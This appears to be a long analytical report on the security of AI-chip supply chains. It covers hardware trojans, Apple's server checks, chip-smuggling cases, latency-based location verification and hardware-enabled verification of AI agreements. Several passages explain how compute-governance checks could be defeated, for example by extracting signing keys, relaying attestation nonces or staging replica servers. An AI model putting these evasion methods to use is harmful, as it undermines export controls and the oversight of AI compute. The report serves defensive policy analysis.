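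A European factory would give a European government less assurance. NVIDIA would still design the chip in the US, sign its firmware and issue the certificates that attestation relies on. A European buyer who worries about the designer, or about what US law might require of it, gains little from overseeing the chip's manufacture in Germany. The NSA's interceptions show that equipment can be at risk from the authorities of the country that ships it.

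### When insiders work together

A secure factory also helps less if the attacker has accomplices elsewhere. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, tried to rank such combinations for the US standards agency, NIST. They considered three people who could insert a trojan: the designer, the integrator who combines the blocks of the design, and the manufacturer. If all three work together, the threat scores 10, the maximum. The researchers then removed one at a time:

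- Without the manufacturer, the score falls to 8.
- Without the designer, it falls to 6.

In this ranking, a malicious designer is more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer. The designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, while the manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, which makes the trojan easier to detect. The integrator ranks between them. Collusion increases the danger partly because colluders can insert several trojans, and the attack can succeed if inspectors miss just one.

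The scores are only a ranking, so they don't mean that securing the foundry cuts the risk by 20%. Rekhi and colleagues based the ranking on judgement and deliberately left it to others to build a quantitative scale. One of their reasons for ranking manufacturers low looks weaker since the 2026 work on look-alike cells, because a foundry that swaps one cell for another adds no hardware. Manufacturers may therefore deserve a higher rank. The high rank for designers seems right, because comparing a chip with its layout can't expose a trojan already in the layout.

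Testing deserves more attention than it usually gets. A tester can't insert a trojan into a finished chip, but Rekhi and colleagues call this stage critical because a compromised tester can let bad chips through. A government that pays for a secure foundry but sends the chips to an unvetted test house is still exposed to that risk.

Collusion also weakens logic locking, a technique that lets a company use a foundry it doesn't trust. The designer adds gates that keep the circuit from working properly until someone loads a secret key. The foundry never receives the key, which makes the design harder for it to understand, but whoever loads the key can reveal it. In the researchers' second ranking, a foundry becomes more dangerous when it works with someone who owns a working, unlocked chip, because the foundry has experience of many designs and the chip's owner can see how this one behaves.

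### Leaving a foundry less room

Designers can also make a layout harder to alter. A typical layout fills only 60–70% of the places where cells could go, because the wiring needs room, and an attacker could put a trojan in the rest. To prevent this, designers can pack the whole layout more tightly or fill the gaps near the most sensitive wires with cells whose removal an inspector would notice.

Trippel and colleagues, working at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, built a tool to measure how much these defences achieve. It takes a finished layout and a list of known trojans, and scores three things:

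- how much open space the layout has, and whether it is in large pieces or scattered
- how thoroughly other wiring blocks access to the sensitive wires
- how far the open space is from those wires

The tool then counts the ways a foundry could fit each trojan into the layout; the ideal count is zero. The researchers applied it to more than 60 layouts of three designs, a small processor and two specialised circuits, all for a 45 nm process. Some defences were ineffective. Others reduced the count but still left tens to thousands of ways to insert a trojan.

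The largest trojan in the test needed 187 standard cells and the smallest only two, which helps explain why filling gaps isn't enough. Trippel and colleagues conclude that designers should also crowd the wiring around sensitive signals.

This measurement is better than a ranking by judgement because anyone with a layout can repeat it. In the researchers' experience, lower counts mean more work for the attacker, but the count isn't a probability. An attacker needs only one opening, so a layout with ten isn't a hundred times safer than one with a thousand. The tool also assumes that everyone except the foundry is honest, and it covers only trojans that add circuitry. A completely full layout would get a perfect score even if the foundry could still swap look-alike cells.

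Nobody appears to have published such a score for a large accelerator. NVIDIA could calculate one, because it has the layouts. A buyer could ask for the result but would have to take NVIDIA's word for it.

### Records that follow a part

A hardware bill of materials lists the components in a product, usually with their makers and part numbers. Operators can use it to quickly find servers that contain a recalled power supply or a banned memory chip. But the list alone doesn't prove what is in a server, and it may describe the server model rather than the particular machine delivered.

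A platform certificate is a signed record for one machine. It works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer records the make, model and serial number of each main component.
2. The manufacturer signs the list together with the identity of a security chip on the board, which holds a secret key.
3. When the machine arrives, the buyer checks the signature and has the security chip prove that it holds the right key.
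4. Software reads the details of the components that are actually present and compares them with the list.
5. If something differs, the buyer investigates. After a legitimate repair, the company that did it signs an update to the record.

NIST has tested this approach for laptops and servers in a practical guide, SP 1800-34, using both commercial and open-source tools. The aim is to let a buyer verify that a computer's components and firmware are genuine and that nobody has unexpectedly altered them during manufacture, delivery or use. According to the guide, most organisations consider only the visible state of a device. NIST explains that the method depends on manufacturers storing the necessary information in each device, so a buyer can't add it afterwards.

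Chip companies also want better records. At a workshop in April 2025, companies including AMD, Intel and Qualcomm named traceability as their top goal for both the following year and 2028–2029 (NIST, 2026). They later agreed to bring in businesses that buy chips, such as large cloud companies and car makers. The standards are still at an early stage. NIST's framework for sharing traceability records was in its second draft when the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) commented on it in October 2025.

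### How a record loses its part

A signature protects the record from alteration, but it doesn't attach the record to the object. That link can break in several ways.

A memory module can keep its serial number after someone replaces its chips, so its label is weak evidence of what it contains. One counterfeit DDR5 module, for example, had older chips under its metal cover.

Checking a server against its certificate doesn't reveal an added implant that has no identifier, because software can only list components that report one. If someone intercepts the server and adds a small implant without removing or replacing anything, every item on the certificate still matches.

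**A part can report false details.** Components report their own details, often through firmware. The iLOBleed malware displayed a false version number, and a compromised network card could also report the serial number the buyer expects.

If someone tampers with a machine before the manufacturer compiles the parts list, the certificate will match the tampered machine.

Honest mistakes in the records also cause false alarms. A GB200 rack has 1.2 million parts, most of them too small or simple to have a serial number. If 1% have a serial number that software can read, and one record in a thousand contains a clerical error, each rack would produce about 12 mismatches, and a delivery of 100 racks about 1,200. Staff who find that nearly every mismatch is a clerical error will soon stop checking them carefully.

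A secret key inside a chip is a much stronger link than a serial number, but it identifies only that chip. The security chip that anchors a platform certificate can prove that it is the original, and it could still do so after being moved to another board. Comparing the other components with the certificate should reveal the move, but this relies on parts to report on themselves accurately, so a careful buyer also needs to look inside the machine.

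### How Apple checks its AI servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the fullest public example of a company doing this for AI. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's iPhone or Mac. When it launched in 2024, it ran only on servers Apple had built around its own chips. Apple assumed that a skilled attacker might get physical access to a server, a possibility that Intel and AMD exclude from the threat models for their processors.

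Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how factory staff inventory each server's components and photograph them in high resolution, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again, comparing data from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company watches. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks. The keys are rooted in a security processor called the Secure Enclave, which is unrelated to the Pentagon programme of the same name. A user's iPhone or Mac won't send data to a server that lacks a valid certificate.

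These steps address several weaknesses of a paper record. The images cover components that can't report a serial number, so an extra chip on the board should stand out. The tamper switch covers shipping, which is when the NSA intercepted equipment. Because several teams are involved, one dishonest employee shouldn't be able to approve a bad server alone, and the observer makes it harder for the teams to agree to skip a check.

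The process wouldn't catch a trojan that a foundry had put inside a processor. It starts after the components are made, so the processors in the reference images would already contain the trojan, and pictures of components on a board can't show individual transistors. But Apple is unusually well placed to judge its own hardware, because it designed the main chip and has the layout.

Apple also tries to make tampering with only a few servers less useful. A user's device encrypts each request for a small group of servers, and the system that proposes the group doesn't receive the user's identity. Apple's announcement doesn't give the real numbers, but suppose there are 10,000 servers, each group contains 50, and an attacker controls one server. That server could decrypt at most about 0.5% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose. This is a good defense against targeted tampering,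 which random inspection is worst at finding. It suits a service with millions of interchangeable users better than a company that trains one valuable model on all its servers at once.

### What outsiders can check

Apple publishes the software images that its servers run so that outsiders can examine them. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a technical guide and rewards for finding flaws. Researchers can also run a simulated server on their own Macs.

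None of this lets a researcher look at the circuit board of a server in Apple's data centre. The 2024 announcement doesn't name the outside observer, explain how sharp the images are or how staff compare them, or state how many servers have failed the checks. The number of failures would be especially useful, although zero could mean either that tampering is rare or that the checks don't work. Apple could find out by slipping in altered servers to see whether the teams notice, but the announcement doesn't mention any such test.

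Apple publishes an independent auditor's reports on whether its controls worked throughout a period, and lists one for April 2026. The reports are meant to give "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. An audit like this is good evidence that a company follows its own procedures, but weaker evidence that those procedures would stop a foreign intelligence service. It also does little to reassure a government that distrusts Apple itself.

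### The move to Google and NVIDIA hardware

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to servers in Google's cloud, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. This hardware is closer to what most AI companies use, and the published protections differ from the earlier ones. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of every Google server in the system. Entries can be added, but they can't be deleted or changed without detection. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple also requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies.

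The June announcement mentions neither imaging before sealing nor tamper switches. Apple or Google may still use them, but the announcement doesn't confirm that the checks from 2024 carried over. Apple wrote that the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

The ledger makes it hard to slip an unrecorded server into the system, but it can't show that a listed server is still physically the same. The second root of trust is a real improvement. If an attacker had a 1% chance of defeating each root, and the chances were independent, the chance of defeating both would be 0.01%. But the chances are not independent for an attacker who can open the server and work on both, as Google's own technicians can.

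*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Google puts its own security chip, Titan, in servers across its fleet to check the hardware and the start-up process. Google also worked with Apple on open-source host software that outsiders can inspect. The post focuses on running servers and doesn't describe what Google does when a server is delivered.

Google's Titan chip protects the company well against suppliers and intruders. It gives little assurance to a customer who worries about Google itself, because Google designed and installed it. For that customer, useful evidence has to come from Intel's or NVIDIA's root of trust.

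## Export controls that depend on knowing where chips are

An accelerator can pass every test described so far and still be in a country where export rules prohibit it. Since October 2022, the US has restricted exports to China of advanced accelerators and the servers that contain them. An expert quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office behind the rules, cannot reliably tell where chips end up after the first export. C4ADS, a research group that traces illicit trade, found in September 2026 that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China by routes that included university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia.

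### The replica servers

On March 19, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people for allegedly conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. Prosecutors didn't name the manufacturer, but *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) identifies it as Supermicro. The three were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

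According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The department values the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 at at least $510 million. It gives no total for servers diverted over the whole period, which may be less than the $2.5 billion the company spent.

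To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some were in a warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025. Sun and another broker later allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Prosecutors call this an "attempt" to pass the inspection and do not say in their announcement whether it worked.

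Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four felony counts on October 8, including obstruction of justice, and that the court had moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the first indictment.

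On December 8, prosecutors unsealed an expanded indictment that adds another defendant, Shuwei Shao. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the diversion was done for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, and its customers. Megaspeed had said in November that no verifiable evidence supported press reports about its NVIDIA business. The trial date was set before the new indictment and may change again.

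In a related case, Taiwan indicted nine people in August for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026, citing *Ars Technica*). They reportedly include a senior manager at NVIDIA and two Supermicro employees.

Supermicro is not a defendant and told Fortune that it was cooperating with investigators. Sun's plea makes it likely that the scheme existed in some form, but it doesn't settle what the others did or knew. (Nothing in the case concerns the spy chips that Bloomberg described.)

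### Why counting boxes isn't enough

If prosecutors are right, the replicas exploited a weak kind of audit. An auditor who counts boxes and checks serial numbers against an invoice confirms that the boxes and stickers are there, but both can be present without a working accelerator.

Testing a few servers properly would have been more useful than counting all of them. If every server in a warehouse is a replica, switching on one is enough to detect the fraud. If half are replicas, a random sample of five will include at least one replica about 97% of the time. Sampling works well against a smuggler who has shipped most of the real servers, because he needs many replicas to replace them, but much less well against someone who has diverted only 1% of a delivery.

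Switching on a server takes more effort than reading a label, since the inspector needs power, cooling and perhaps a rack. But expensive servers still in boxes months after delivery are already suspicious.

A more careful replica might switch on and display the right model name. The inspector could then ask each GPU to sign a nonce, the fresh random number used in attestation. A replica has no certified key, so it can't produce a valid signature. But a device in the warehouse could secretly pass the nonce to the real GPU in China and return its signature. The signature proves that the GPU exists but doesn't show where it is, so the inspector would still have to establish its location.

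### Timing a signal

The most widely discussed answer is to measure how quickly the GPU replies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, which relies on trusted "landmark servers" in known places. It works roughly like this:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and sends it back.
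3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. Software calculates the farthest the chip could be, given that no signal travels faster than light.
5. Other landmark servers repeat the measurement, and the chip must be somewhere within the range of all of them.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is

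distance = speed × time / 2.

At about 200 km per millisecond, the speed of light in optical fiber, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because a radio link through air is nearly that fast. That raises the limit to 1,500 km. The chip will usually be much closer than either limit, since the 10 milliseconds also include time spent on cable detours, network equipment delays and the chip's signing.

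For example, Singapore is a little under 2,000 km from the main island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds is at most 1,800 km away, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in vacuum, so it isn't in China. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within about one millisecond, and a busy network can easily add more delay than that.

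The method's main strength is that a smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Forwarding the nonce to a GPU in China doesn't help, since the detour takes time.

The same property means that a slow reply proves very little, because the chip may have moved or the network may be congested. An expert quoted by Reuters in 2025 said the government could separate chips that very probably haven't been smuggled from chips that need a closer look. A chip that never replies belongs in the second group, but somebody has to notice that it is missing. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think-tank study, therefore suggests combining the timing check with a central register of chips.

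CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that timing checks and physical inspections are the two best methods, and that timing checks are more cost-effective. It recommends combining timing checks with a small number of inspections. IAPS had estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is about the price of a few AI servers, so cost is a weak objection even if the estimate is ten times too low.

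Accuracy is a bigger limitation. CSET puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relies on another outlet's account. A signal in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back. An accuracy of 32 km is enough to tell Malaysia from China in most cases, but not to tell one data centre from its neighbour.

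Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a different check, in which neighbouring systems keep confirming that they can still reach each other. This would detect a smuggler removing a few servers from a site, but not someone moving the whole group together, because it doesn't establish where the group is.

### What a fast reply takes for granted

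The response time is evidence of a chip's location only if the reply comes from that chip. If someone copied the chip's secret key onto an ordinary computer near the landmark server, that computer could reply on time while the chip ran in another country. In 2025, researchers forged attestation reports with keys taken from Intel and AMD processors. No one is publicly known to have taken a key from an NVIDIA GPU this way, but a smuggler with thousands of GPUs would have the physical access and a strong reason to try.

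The check also depends on the firmware that handles the key, which must sign only with its own chip's key and never reveal it. A flaw that let an intruder run code in that firmware could defeat the check without anyone physically extracting the key from the chip. The landmark servers must also report accurately and be where they are supposed to be, although a government can run them itself.

This makes the check strongest against smugglers who resell what they buy, and weaker against a state that can spend months on a chip in a laboratory. Voltgrid News relays a similar warning that an adversary with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. Even so, extracting a separate key from every GPU would take a state much more work than moving stickers.

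Even a perfect location check wouldn't identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and they will all correctly report that they are in Malaysia. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in November 2026 with rules on remote access. The rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

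### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The phrase suggests a circuit inside the chip, but the bill uses it more broadly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which also allows software, firmware and physical measures. The drafted options include inspections of the site, statements by the company and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). (That article calls the company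 statements "attestations", but they appear to be assurances from people, unlike the signed reports that devices produce.)

If the act became law, the Commerce Department would have one year to choose among these options and impose a requirement. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

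The act's effect would therefore depend on Commerce's choice. If the department accepted periodic inventories alone, a company could comply by undergoing roughly the kind of audit that the replica servers were allegedly built to pass. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections don't have to be random or at short notice, so a buyer could prepare for them. This is a good objection, since prosecutors allege that Sun prepared the replicas before the inspectors came.

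Inspections are still worth keeping as an option because some data centres are deliberately cut off from the internet, so their chips can't respond to a landmark server. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, argues that audits give such sites a way to comply. An inspector could combine the two methods by bringing a trusted device to serve as the landmark.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the act and two other chip bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, which Politico called "a significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*,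 2026).

Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that Bloomberg expected the text within days. The act was not yet law on December 4. Faisal describes it as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so inventory monitoring alone may still be enough. Of the other two bills, one would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

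### Can the industry do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that when technical safeguards came up in private talks, NVIDIA's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

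One supporter's memory of private conversations is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with other evidence. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track chips already existed. According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated timing checks on NVIDIA's H100. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also back the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though they might gain business from it.

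NVIDIA's own product, Fleet Intelligence, is better evidence. The free, open-source software, which NVIDIA announced in December 2025, monitors GPUs across data centres. According to Martin, customers can use it to see where their GPUs are, check their health and verify their integrity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays.

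NVIDIA was slow to present Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling. In October 2026 it avoided a direct question on the subject from *MIT Technology Review* and called the diversion of controlled products "insignificant". On November 30 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the US to use the software, which it described as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers containing NVIDIA chips are being smuggled into China.

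Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so location software can clearly run on a large scale. This doesn't show that the software resists cheating, because most of its customers presumably installed it to manage their own machines and had no reason to cheat. It therefore seems wrong to call timing checks infeasible, though it may be fair to call them untested against determined smugglers.

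The new requirement also has gaps. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for operators who refuse. It also reports that NVIDIA supports the tool's attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. According to Patel, the servers in the Supermicro case held both Blackwell B200s and older H200s, so the attestation would not have covered the H200s.

More importantly, NVIDIA announced the rule only for companies that rent out accelerators. A university or a shell company that claims to be buying for its own use would fall outside it, and C4ADS found that university purchases are an active smuggling route. NVIDIA also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. If those visits involve counting boxes, they have the same weakness as the 2025 audit.

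Honest resellers face some extra work. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed screening. But he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped those customers get approval. That incentive could be effective because buyers would have to explain why they refused a free tool.

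### Would a mandate make chips less secure?

NVIDIA's second objection is that controls built into a chip are themselves security weaknesses. David Reber, its chief security officer, made this case in August 2025 while denying that the H20 contained a back door. He argued that if an outsider can disable a chip, hackers and hostile governments can try to gain the same power, and the chip's owner cannot remove the control.

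This argument is strong when applied to remote shutdown. Anyone who steals the key that authorises a shutdown, or can force its holder to use it, could stop data centres around the world. As the Microsemi dispute showed, a single key can open every chip of the same type. A foreign buyer would also have to trust the US government never to shut down its chips over an unrelated dispute.

Supporters of the bill reply that it doesn't require a switch. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that companies would only have to detect and report possible diversion, and that a timing check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. The chip's root of trust signs a random number, which reveals nothing about a customer's model. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* also treats tracking chips and stopping unlicensed ones from starting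 as separate goals, and describes the second as technically harder.

The reply is right about the bill, and the difference between a check that only reports and one that can also stop a chip matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a check wrongly fails 0.1% of a million accelerators. If it only reports, somebody has to investigate 1,000 chips that are working normally. If it also controls whether a chip may run, those 1,000 chips stop, and a fault in the central system could stop all million.

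Location reporting still carries some risk. Any extra software on a server may have flaws, and a database of accelerator locations would interest spies, particularly if it covered military sites. Publishing the source code, as NVIDIA has done with Fleet Intelligence, lets customers examine what the tool collects. A location check also gives NVIDIA little power it doesn't already have, because the company writes and signs the GPU's firmware.

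Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which would pose a harder problem. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check that the licence is valid before the chip can connect. Whoever issues the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence, so NVIDIA's argument applies fully to this proposal.

The fact that the two bills are separate may not reassure foreign buyers. China's regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking as one reason to suspect the H20 before Congress had passed anything. CSIS also asks whether built-in controls would preserve trust in American technology abroad. Congress could ease some of this worry by expressly forbidding remote shutdown in the Chip Security Act, although a later Congress could repeal the ban.

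## Verifying AI agreements with chips that neither side fully trusts

Export controls limit where accelerators go. An international agreement could also limit what their owners do with them, for example by capping the size of training runs or requiring safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. The party that claims to follow such rules is the prover, and the party that checks the claim is the verifier. In an agreement between the US and China, each government would play both roles.

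Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how such checks might work against a government determined to cheat. They considered only violations that use thousands of accelerators for several months, and assumed that the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the data centre and the users might all collude on government orders, so the verifier can't count on any of them to expose the others. Most research on hardware security assumes at least one of these parties is honest.

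### Four gaps to close

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four parts:

- confirming that declared work is what the accelerators actually did
- confirming that this work follows the rules
- confirming that known data centres did no undeclared work
- confirming that there are no hidden data centres

A cheating government has to get past only one of these checks, and it will presumably pick the easiest. If the verifier had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre and be caught about 20% of the time, even if the 90% were raised to 99%. The chance of passing the easiest check is only an approximate measure of the whole scheme, because a government might combine several violations that are each too small to notice.

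### Three ways to build checks into the hardware

The most modest proposal is for accelerators to keep signed records of their work. In the version that Baker and colleagues outline, it would go roughly like this:

1. Before a job starts, the prover declares whether it is training a model or running one, and where in memory the model and data will be.
2. Software that secure boot keeps in place compares the declaration with the code and data that the chips actually process.
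3. The chips sign a certificate of the result, which doesn't reveal the model itself.
4. The verifier checks the certificates and adds up the computing time they cover.

Adding up the chip-hours on the certificates is meant to catch a prover who deletes one it wants to hide. For example, 10,000 accelerators running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the certificates cover only 20 million, the prover has to explain the missing 1.6 million, which is enough to run about 740 accelerators for the whole period. Checking that the declaration matches the real work is harder, and nobody has fully solved it. A prover could disguise a model's weights as some other kind of data.

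Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were already developing signed training records based on confidential computing in 2025. Petrie and Aarne think such software would be quick to deploy but probably not secure against a skilled opponent with unrestricted physical access. It also can't stop a developer from running other software that keeps no records.

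A stricter proposal is a chip that would run for a limited time or amount of computation, then stop or slow down until it received a new signed licence. The verifier would issue the licence only if the chip's records were in order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one scheme in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. Another scheme would scatter thousands of tiny off-switches across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 switches would take up about 0.5% of an H100, though Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough to include protection against physical attacks.

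Licences could help with hidden data centres, because an undeclared chip couldn't get a licence. But they would also create the danger of remote shutdown that NVIDIA raised. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, the prover could issue its own licences from a few chips that the verifier watches, so the verifier sees every licence but can't veto any.

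The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Each accelerator, or small group of them, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor". The processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, examine the data and instructions passing through, and sign claims such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation to train". If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, they would trigger a mechanism to erase its secret keys and, optionally, permanently disable the accelerator.

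The rules could change through firmware updates, which might need the approval of several governments. The processor could also block an accelerator that hadn't installed an update for, say, three months.

Petrie and Aarne like the idea of putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which data already has to pass through. The processor could then treat the accelerator as a black box, without relying on data it reports about its own work. But the processor would have to keep up with the traffic. They estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power. The enclosure must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip without giving an intruder a way in.

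| Proposal | What must be true of the hardware |
|---|---|
| Signed records of workloads | Nobody can turn off secure boot or copy a signing key without leaving evidence; the CPUs are as secure as the accelerators; the verifier knows how many accelerators there are |
| Chips that refuse unapproved work | Nobody can bypass the lock, even by physically altering the chip; nobody can forge a licence; all the accelerators that matter have the lock |
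| flexHEG | All data passes through the guarantee processor; the enclosure reacts before an intruder reaches the keys; the processor has no backdoor |

Tamper-evident hardware is enough for signed records, because a government that is pretending to comply can't risk an inspector finding a broken seal. Locks have to be tamper-proof, since a government that has decided to leave the agreement openly won't care what the inspector finds.

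### Six obstacles

Baker and colleagues give six reasons to doubt the security features built into AI chips:

1. Their track record is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module from Intel that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. On the other hand, iPhones have become much harder to break into than they were a decade ago.
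2. Security practice is weak. Chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and in 2025 NVIDIA had no programme of rewards for people who found flaws. Its GPUs also had no region devoted solely to security.
3. Security can reduce a chip's performance or delay its launch, so companies have a commercial reason to put it second.
4. The verifier may not trust the supply chain. A Chinese inspector has little reason to accept a certificate that depends on NVIDIA's keys, and an American one would feel the same about Huawei's.
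5. The prover controls the chip's surroundings, including the building, the power supply and the network. With physical access of this kind, researchers forged attestation reports from Intel and AMD servers in 2025.
6. Nobody can patch a flaw in the circuit itself, or in firmware that the manufacturer has written permanently into the chip.

Companies could improve their security practice if customers or governments insisted, and better track records might follow. The other four obstacles come from how companies make and use fast chips and would be much harder to remove.

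Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing insecure accelerators would cost $120 billion, assuming 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. NVIDIA shipped roughly that many data-centre GPUs in 2023, so the figure is now too low for a worldwide replacement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, which would cost $606 billion to replace at the same price. The extra cost would be lower, since owners replace their accelerators every few years anyway. Waiting for them to do so would save money but delay the agreement.

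### Each side fears the other's hardware

A verifier who doesn't trust the prover's chips could bring its own monitoring devices. But a device that can read an accelerator's data could be used to steal the prover's model, and one that can interrupt the data could be used to halt its data centre. The verifier, in turn, fears that the prover will rig the accelerators or tamper with the monitoring devices after installation.

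The proposed solutions start with a simple, open design that both sides would use and might develop together. A small processor that only checks rules is far easier to examine than an accelerator, and Petrie and colleagues suggest building on OpenTitan or Caliptra. Publishing the design also helps a cheater look for flaws, so Baker and colleagues consider keeping some details of the checks confidential.

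Both sides would also oversee manufacture and assembly to make sure the factory follows the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying three processors from different manufacturers, giving them the same calculation and accepting the majority result. One rigged processor then couldn't approve a violation by itself, but they warn that it might still be able to sabotage the accelerator.

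Inspectors would check the finished devices by tearing down a random sample. A small processor is much easier to image than an accelerator, whose main die alone could take years of microscope time. But random sampling is much better at finding widespread tampering than at finding a single altered device. It therefore protects the verifier more than the prover, because a government would have to rig many devices to hide a large violation, while a spy might need only one in the right place.

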